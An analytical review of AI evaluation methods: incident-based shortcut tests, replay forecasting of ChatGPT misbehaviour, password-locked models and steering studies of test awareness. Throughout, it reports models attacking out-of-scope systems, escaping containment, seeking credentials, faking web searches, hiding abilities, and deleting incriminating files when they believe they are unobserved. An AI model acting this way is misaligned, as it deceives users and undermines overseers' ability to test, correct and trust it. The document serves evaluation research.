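Mowshowitz asks how OpenAI will catch behaviours it did not anticipate, and the results for Astra offer a partial answer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest cybersecurity tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut near each one. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to target this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions more generally, so the result is some evidence that the effect of those penalties carried over to a new situation.

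The AI Security Institute based its simulated exercise on different incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets in this exercise, so its perfect score of zero on OpenAI's test, which was based on one incident, did not predict its result on a test based on others. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so the testers can't yet say whether it would do the same to real targets. OpenAI itself warns that a zero on its test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

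Developers can learn more from an incident by varying its details, such as who gives the conflicting instruction, how late in the run it arrives, or whether the forbidden action can be undone. These variations may reveal failures similar to the known one, but probably not kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

Replaying ordinary work depends less on guesswork. OpenAI had both models redo the final turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most kinds of misbehaviour became less common, but the monitor flagged searches for passwords and other credentials more often. A test built around an earlier incident could easily have missed that increase. But because each model wrote only the last turn, the method gives little information about failures that build up over many turns.

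In the weeks just before OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, when it had already begun restoring access to that model, the Hugging Face break-in revealed two problems that better test questions would not have fixed. First, the break-in started in evaluations that lacked the protections OpenAI used elsewhere. OpenAI later found that its standard software and system prompt for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. Second, a team at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

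Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. He told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that a long task can create new risks as it goes on, so each new capability a model acquires should prompt a reassessment. Reassessment would help with failures nobody had predicted, as long as the assessors can recognise them.

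In September, OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's earlier repairs did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, another internal model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

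## Replaying real conversations to forecast GPT-5 misbehaviour

After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that the model would open its browser tool, use it as a calculator, and then behave as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". The behaviour is minor, but OpenAI twice failed to predict how common it would be. No test scored it in GPT-5.1. Before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI did score it in realistic conversations, but forecast only about a twentieth of the rate it later measured.

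### A behaviour with no scorer

OpenAI classes calculator use as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially", which suggests that training had rewarded the act of searching. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) labels the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a different incentive. Neither account includes an experiment showing which reward caused the behaviour.

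It is easier to say why testing missed the habit in GPT-5.1. The behaviour occurred in ordinary situations, but OpenAI was not yet tracking it, so the coverage gap was in the scoring. The behaviour was common enough to show up in a modest sample. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases the company studied. That puts it above 300 per 100,000 responses, so 1,000 ordinary conversations would have had about a 95% chance of containing a case. A change in how people used ChatGPT doesn't explain the miss, since Sheahan and Carroll drew out the behaviour at a similar rate with public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

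### How the replay study worked

In June 2026, OpenAI published a study of whether replay could find such behaviours before release and forecast how common they would be. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The method has six steps:

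1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list, and add any that matter.
4. Freeze the scoring. Each kind of misbehaviour gets its own grader, whose instructions no longer change.
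5. Use the share of responses that each grader flags as the forecast of incidence after release.
6. After release, run the same graders on real responses and compare.

For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others covered deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The team measured real use from 7 to 21 days after release. Replayed conversations also looked natural to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

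Freezing the graders prevents a change in scoring from being mistaken for a change in behaviour. However, it also means a successful forecast is not evidence that the grader is accurate. If a grader misses half of all harassment, it will miss about half in both the replays and real use, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but most were not final until after the launch. The team registered a first set in early March, which it says was before the release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team could not have fitted the forecasts to them. However, a developer deciding whether to launch would have had only the March figures. The revision also did not improve every estimate. The system card's figure for harassment was about 47 per 100,000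 and the revised forecast was 36.5, but the real figure was 63.4. The forecasts for earlier releases were all retrospective.

### Predicting which way a behaviour will go

OpenAI's usual safety scores come from difficult prompts, which are real prompts that have drawn bad answers before. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and replayed conversations predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common in the next model. Across three releases, real incidence changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and difficult prompts did so in 7.

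The difference comes from five cases in which only replay was right, three of which concern extremism. None of the models gave a disallowed answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, so their scores were tied, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Extremist answers are also very rare in real use. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 corresponds to about two responses in 200,000. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and difficult prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where incidence changed by less than 1.5-fold, difficult prompts were right nine times and replay eight, which is close to guessing for both.

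Scores on difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. To turn these scores into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the prompts about non-violent crime, which the line converted into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. Replaying real conversations gave a forecast of 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

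Replay gave the better forecast in six of nine categories. To test whether this advantage could be due to chance, the researchers reversed the signs of the nine score differences in all 512 possible combinations. In 24 of these, the average difference favoured replay at least as strongly as the actual average did, which gives p = 0.047. But the researchers had corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating the result as confirmatory. The rival forecast was also fairly easy to beat, since it was a line through three points.

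### The guess that nothing will change

A developer can also forecast without running any tests, by assuming that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. For GPT-5.4, this forecast was hard to improve on.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If graders flag K of N real responses and the forecast was p, then:

loss per response = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

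Replay had a lower (better) loss than the no-change guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. A test of whether replay was better found no support for this (p = 0.66).

A few common behaviours dominate this average. The same proportional error adds about a hundred times as much to it for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 as for one that occurs 3 times. Replay did much worse than the no-change guess on invented facts and calculator use, and much better on lies about tools. The differences in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out. Without calculator use, the two methods would have had nearly the same average error.

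A copying error also affected the result. The team first entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000, when it was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the wrong number made the guess that the rate would not change look less accurate than it was. Correcting the error raised p from 0.20 to 0.66 and was enough by itself to make replay worse than the no-change guess on average.

| Behaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
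|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator use | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers point out that many categories hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that replay was closer than a no-change guess in 8 of the 11 that changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. But grouping categories by how much they changed favours replay in one group and the no-change guess in the other. By definition, the no-change guess is off by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories and by less than that in the other nine, where replay was closer only three times. Nobody knows before release which group a category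 will fall into.

Replay's overall accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real incidence was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as 1.5-fold. But misbehaviours differ so much in how common they are that almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that the old model's rates would not change gave about the same correlation as replay (0.87) and about the same median error (1.5-fold). The worst error from assuming no change was roughly fivefold, compared with 21-fold for replay.

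Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than 1.5-fold, and all nine were too low, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

The forecast for lies about tools is the best argument for replay. The behaviour more than tripled, and replay predicted the new level to within 5%, while a forecast that assumed no change would have missed the increase.

### Separating the environment from the conversations

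The largest forecasting error was for calculator use. The forecast implied a fall from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate more than tripled. Chance is unlikely to explain the miss. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, the forecast was based on about three cases, and the upper end of a 95% interval around three cases is about 4.4 per 100,000, far below the actual rate.

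A replay can go wrong because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have (distribution shift), or because the replay software differs from the software that serves real users (environment mismatch). To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran an extra set of replays after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations.

| | Conversations | Environment | Calculator use per 100,000 |
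|---|---|---|---|
| A: forecast | GPT-5.2's | Replay | 1.7 |
| B: same-model replay | GPT-5.4's | Replay | Roughly 0.7 to 4.3 |
| C: real use | GPT-5.4's | Real | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 writes the responses in all three rows. Between A and B only the conversations change, and between B and C only the environment does. The total error is therefore the product of two parts:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

The researchers report that with a perfect environment, their largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. B therefore differs from A by a factor of at most about 2.5, which gives the range in the table. This means the environment accounts for at least an eightfold error in the calculator forecast, so even if GPT-5.4 had answered exactly the messages its users sent, the replay would have shown only a small fraction of the real behaviour.

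This is much stronger evidence than most post-mortems offer. It also counts against the natural assumption that the method's main weakness is its reliance on old conversations.

The researchers are less certain about what was wrong with the environment. They suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replays with a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. Calculator use seems especially vulnerable to such differences because it consists of misusing one tool. If that tool is missing from the replay, or returns an error, the model may have no opportunity to misuse it. But the forecast for lies about tools was almost exact, even though those lies depend on tools too. Either the mismatch affected the browser more than other tools, or errors in opposite directions cancelled out, which the researchers say can occur.

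The 2.5-fold figure may also misstate the effect of the change in conversations, because it was measured in the faulty environment. Suppose that calculator use occurs in 0.1% of responses in two situations, each making up 1% of the old conversations, and that the replay software suppresses it completely in one of them. Suppose also that the suppressed situation grows to 5% of conversations after release. Both sets of replays then show 1 case per 100,000 responses, while real use shows 6, so the whole sixfold error appears to come from the environment. But replaying the old conversations in a perfect environment would have shown 2 per 100,000, which is still a threefold error. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.4, but to rule it out, OpenAI would have to repeat both sets of replays with the improved software.

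People's requests may have changed between A and B, but the earlier answers in each conversation also came from a different model, and models tend to continue in the style of earlier answers. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

Conversations also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, incidence varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although in the categories that varied most, the variation between models was larger. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. An investigator who sees a behaviour become somewhat more common after a launch should check how much its incidence varied before the launch. The researchers sampled from a long period for breadth, but now think that using only the latest conversations might have been better.

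### Would replay have caught the habit in GPT-5.1?

Williams and colleagues say that their automated search for new misbehaviour would have found calculator use before GPT-5.1's release. They ran the search after the fact, on GPT-5 conversations replayed with GPT-5.1. Calculator use was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, and OpenAI had already found it by other means. The claim that replay can reveal unknown problems therefore rests on one success, which the researchers call "limited positive evidence". They also note that the behaviour was relatively common.

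The behaviour's frequency probably mattered a great deal to whether the search could find it. If the search needs ten cases, as the researchers assumed for GPT-5.4, a behaviour must occur about 5 times per 100,000 replays to be found in 200,000. GPT-5.1's rate was so high that replays could have failed to reproduce most of the cases and the search would still have found ten. If the behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.4, where the replay rate was 1.7 per 100,000, the search would have found about three cases. It might well have missed the behaviour, even though the rate in real use was 35 per 100,000. A mismatch between the replay environment and the real one can therefore hide a new behaviour entirely, as well as make the forecast for a known one inaccurate.

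The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. There may have been none to find, or the audit may have missed it.

### Better replays

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the replay software as experimental and acknowledges "significant biases" in some estimates. Replays of GPT-5.5 showed more invented facts than replays of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. For example, a grader might mistake an altered name used by the model for an invented one.

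OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares GPT-5.5's behaviour in replays of its own conversations with its behaviour in real use. The median difference in rates was 1.2-fold for disallowed content, where most differences were small enough to be chance, and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be chance. OpenAI also began comparing replays of the new model with replays of the old one, rather than with the old one's real rates. If the replay software halves how often a behaviour occurs in both models, the ratio between them is still correct. This does not help when the software affects one model more than the other.

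No calculator use appeared in the replays of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but it is strong evidence that the behaviour is gone only if the improved replays can reproduce it in a model known to have it. A low median error doesn't show that they can, because the GPT-5.4 forecasts had a median error of only about 1.5-fold, yet the forecast for calculator use was off 21-fold.

The improvements changed the software so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz welcomes the attention to real use but complains more generally that changes of method make many of the card's measurements incompatible with earlier ones. One remedy would be to run the old software alongside the new version for at least one release.

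Coding agents are harder to replay than chats. A single run can involve hundreds of commands that change files or contact other systems, and OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased model execute them again. Instead, a second language model simulates the tools' responses. OpenAI gives it the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to identify the real run in pairs of one real and one simulated run. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% with all the aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

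That test shows that the simulation looks real to one judge, but a model might still behave differently in it. Same-model replay checks this more directly, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated coding work as OpenAI's staff had seen it do in practice. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the method to predict that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of staff use then showed increases "of similar magnitude". However, some of the replayed work came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's work.

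### What replay cannot see

Even a perfect replay covers only the conversations OpenAI includes. The ChatGPT study excluded people who don't allow their data to be used for improving models, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, and all conversations with attached files. It also excluded Temporary Chats, which people may choose because a subject is sensitive. If misbehaviour is more common in any of these, neither the forecast nor the check after release will show it, because both exclude the same conversations.

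Old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. The change in abilities from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was fairly small, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change.

The ChatGPT replays and the coding-task replays both cover only one response at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But that result is for the tracked categories, so it is little evidence about behaviours that appear only in long conversations.

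OpenAI says its experiments were limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. To study rarer ones, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. If a developer replays risky conversations at 50 times their normal share, each case found there counts as one-fiftieth of a case in the forecast. This makes better use of a fixed number of replays if the developer can tell beforehand which conversations are risky. That would have been difficult for a habit like calculator use, which began in ordinary requests that nobody had thought dangerous.

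## Models that behave differently or show less ability in tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Most tests are much easier to recognise than replayed conversations, which GPT-5.2 could hardly tell from real ones. A test can also miss an ability that a model has because the prompt is poorly written, a tool is missing or the model gets too few attempts.

Investigators have to get a model to do a task before they can conclude that a test missed its ability to do it. To show that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, they have to find out what it would have done if it hadn't recognised it.

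### "Cannot" and "did not"

A model that succeeds at a task in testing can usually do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) write that a model "exhibits" an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Because nobody can try every prompt, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

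Testers therefore reword the task, add tools, allow more time and try again. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On certain multi-step tasks, differences in elicitation (how testers set up the model to show its abilities) changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

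A permissive test set-up can also make a model look more able than it is. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after an improved check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. In one configuration there were 11 such answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks that had allowed this and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, but there is no evidence that it could solve the other three without the leaks.

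When better prompts and tools don't help, testers can fine-tune the model on a few worked examples. A handful of examples can't teach a model to program, so if its code improves sharply after fine-tuning, the model probably had the ability already. Testers should check this reasoning on models whose hidden abilities they know in advance.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size, when the password was missing. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when it had the password.

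They used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 maths problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For each task, they set aside 30% of the problems to try to unlock the model and another 20% to measure the results.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one locked subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. But training on a subject outside the locked set recovered little of the hidden performance.

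The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below its own performance with the password, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. The problem is worse for a model that exceeds every available human expert, because nobody can write examples as good as the best work the model can do.

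The researchers also tried giving the model rewards without examples. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and criticism. It worked badly in maths when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B almost never produces a correct solution, so the rewards had little to reinforce.

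As a check, the researchers trained the locked models on more of the weak model's poor answers. This should not have helped, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Fine-tuning can therefore raise scores even when the examples are poor, so a tester should run a similar check before attributing an improvement to the quality of the examples.

These results come from small 2024 models that were artificially locked, and real hidden abilities may be harder to find. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour specifically, which probably made it easier to bring out. In a toy experiment, models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The method also can't show what a model could do with better tools. But testers can use it to measure how often their techniques miss an ability, which they can't learn from an ordinary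 model's failure.

### One model with two scores

Safeguards can hide an ability too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Yet Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which interfered even though the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

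The lower score is the right one for Fable's users, but a developer judging what thieves could do with stolen weights would need the higher one.

Outside testers had already run into this problem with Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when the safeguards flagged a request sent through the API, the tester got a refusal. The tester could then count the task as a failure or send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code switched to the older model automatically and recorded the switch only in a separate log. A low score could therefore mean that Fable had failed, that it had never attempted the task, or that Opus 4.8 had failed in its place. Testers could tell these cases apart by checking the logs, without running a new experiment.

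### How easily GPT-5.2 recognises a test

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They showed the model complete transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also used one monitor to search its original reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and another to look for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the work would be graded or supervised.

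| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoned that its alignment was being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (maths competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

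Across all the traditional tests, including two of OpenAI's own that the table omits, GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every transcript as a test afterwards, but it had mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them at the time. The rate of recognition during the task could be anywhere between those figures, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

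### Why recognition alone proves little

A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't show that doing so changed its answers. GPT-5.2 recognised almost every AIME problem as a test, but the correct answer to a problem is the same in a test as anywhere else.

The size of the distortion depends on two differences. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and b the share of real use in which it believes so. If a behaviour occurs at rate r₁ when the model believes this and r₀ when it doesn't, and the situations are otherwise the same, then:

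rate in use − rate in test = (a − b)(r₀ − r₁)

When GPT-5.2 is asked whether it is being tested, the share of tests in which it suspects a test (a) is about 0.999, and the share of real use in which it does (b) is about 0.054. If a model with these figures misbehaved 5% of the time when it suspected nothing and 1% when it suspected a test, its misbehaviour rate would be 1.0% in the test and 4.8% in real use. If it misbehaved equally often whether or not it suspected a test, the test would be accurate even if the model recognised it every time.

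Sorting existing transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test can't measure r₀ and r₁ reliably. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* notes that models rarely take harmful actions when they say they are being tested. But a badly written scenario may be easy to recognise as a test and also fail to tempt the model, so the model would have behaved well even if it hadn't recognised the test. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

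Comparing a traditional test with replayed conversations also doesn't isolate the effect of the model recognising a test, because the tasks differ in almost every other way. Investigators have to keep the situation the same and change only what the model believes about it.

### Changing one line of the prompt

The simplest experiment is to add or remove a cue that the model is being tested. In peralice's cheating scenario, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

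This is good evidence that the line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour in that scenario, but telling the model about a test may not be the only reason. The phrase "measures agent behaviour" could also have reminded the model to behave well. Testing a third version of the prompt, with a reminder but no mention of a benchmark, would help separate the two effects.

The 27-point fall may also understate the effect of recognition, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have suspected a test even without the added line. If it suspected a test in 30% of the runs without the line, and cheated in 7% of those, it would have cheated in about 46% of the rest.

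Peralice's other results suggest that this can distort comparisons between models. On a benchmark made up of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it a task from a public benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. Peralice tentatively concluded that the two models exploit weak graders to a similar extent, and that Fable 5.2 mainly avoids the traps it can recognise. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a couple of days' work and very few tasks.

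### Suppressing the recognition itself

Anthropic tried a more direct method, called steering, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction, or vector, in these numbers. Researchers can add or subtract the vector while the model runs to strengthen or weaken the concept without changing the prompt.

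Anthropic used 14 vectors related to tests and fiction. It made four of them by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for its opposite, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. These included features for fake or suspicious content and for living in a simulation.

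Anthropic ran the experiment because Claude increasingly mentioned being tested as training progressed, and because features for fake or fictional content had become more active on the test scenarios. Anthropic also compared the final model with earlier ones by exaggerating the differences between their next-word probabilities. The exaggerated version called one scenario a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that some recognition was present in Sonnet 4.5 but missing from its output.

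Anthropic then subtracted each vector in turn and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct.

| Scenarios | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 normally mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
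| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, Claude normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. It deleted them when researchers subtracted one of the vectors, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even when Anthropic steered the model to suppress this awareness, its worst results were better than those of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. But Anthropic steered only Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some of the scenarios, so a fairer comparison would suppress awareness in both models.

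Anthropic also steered an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. Its rate of misaligned actions rose by more than the final model's, and in some cases exceeded Sonnet 4's. If growing awareness explained all of the improvement during training, the two snapshots should have behaved about equally badly when steered. The final model still behaved better, so training had probably improved it in other ways.

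### Side effects of steering

Steering may change more than a model's awareness of tests. Strong enough steering could impair the model's judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in the case of the deleted files. The steered model did not reason aloud about the deletion, whereas Claude usually does reason aloud when it misbehaves without steering.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering other models changed how often attempts to bypass their safety training succeeded, apparently by interfering with their tendency to refuse. Steering also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. This interference might therefore explain why a model complies with more harmful requests after steering, and the change might have little to do with whether the model thinks it is being tested.

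The standard control is to disturb the model just as strongly in random directions. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to improve how AI models detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. For one model, every vector they had chosen changed the scores about as much as 20 random vectors did, so the change was not evidence that the chosen vectors represented pneumonia.

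Anthropic's vectors passed this check. Ten random features of the same strength as the chosen ones reduced mentions of testing somewhat, but produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots. That makes general damage a less likely explanation, though ten is a small sample given how much the vectors' effects vary. For example, if five of the 14 chosen vectors and none of the random ones had raised the rate of misaligned actions, there would be about a 5% probability of all five being among the chosen vectors by chance.

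The control also fits some vectors better than others. Anthropic matched the strength of the random features to that of its ten chosen features, but the four vectors made from pairs of sentences, including the one in the file-deletion example, varied in strength. Anthropic also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effects it could without obvious deterioration, and excluded garbled transcripts. A subtler loss of judgement could still have gone unnoticed. Running the steered model on ordinary reasoning tasks would show whether its reasoning had become worse in general.

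Comparison with random vectors can't rule out that a chosen vector represents two things at once. If a vector combined awareness of tests with ethical caution, subtracting it would increase misbehaviour even if awareness had no effect. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to represent ethics, but it can't rule it out. The feature for fake or suspicious content seems especially open to this objection, since suspicion also helps in noticing fraud.

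Investigators also need to confirm that steering reduced awareness at all. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a vector that detects a concept very well can push behaviour the opposite way when used for steering. In Anthropic's experiment, every chosen vector reduced how often Claude mentioned a test, but a model might stop mentioning tests and still recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's internal representation of being tested, its expression in words and its effect on behaviour as separate things to measure, because one doesn't reliably predict another.

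A better control is a model whose response to tests is already known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it believed it was being evaluated. It added fewer when researchers steered it towards believing it was in real use. As with a password-locked model, researchers can check a method against a known answer. The habit is harmless and easy to count, but it is artificial, so success with type hints doesn't guarantee that the same steering vectors would isolate awareness in a model facing a moral choice.

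The earlier experiments reviewed in the same paper had mixed results. One study found that steering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Another inserted or removed statements about being tested in open models' written reasoning and found little or no effect on their answers. Together, these results suggest that if awareness of being tested affects behaviour, it may not do so through the written statements.

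### Later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the steering experiment on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts, and effects elsewhere were limited, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, reports more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Later that month, however, Anthropic found that suppressing awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

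Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The first is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. The second is that wondering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, and it would also wonder this about requests from real criminals. If the second explanation is right, b in the formula above would be nearly as high as a for this kind of request, and the test result would be about right despite the large effect of steering.

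Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be very difficult to test. Anthropic could take attempts at misuse from real traffic and check how often the model suspects a test. If the model suspects one about as often as it does in the evaluations, and suppressing the suspicion makes it equally compliant in both, the second reading is probably right. If it rarely suspects a test when the request is real, the evaluations have made it look safer than it is.

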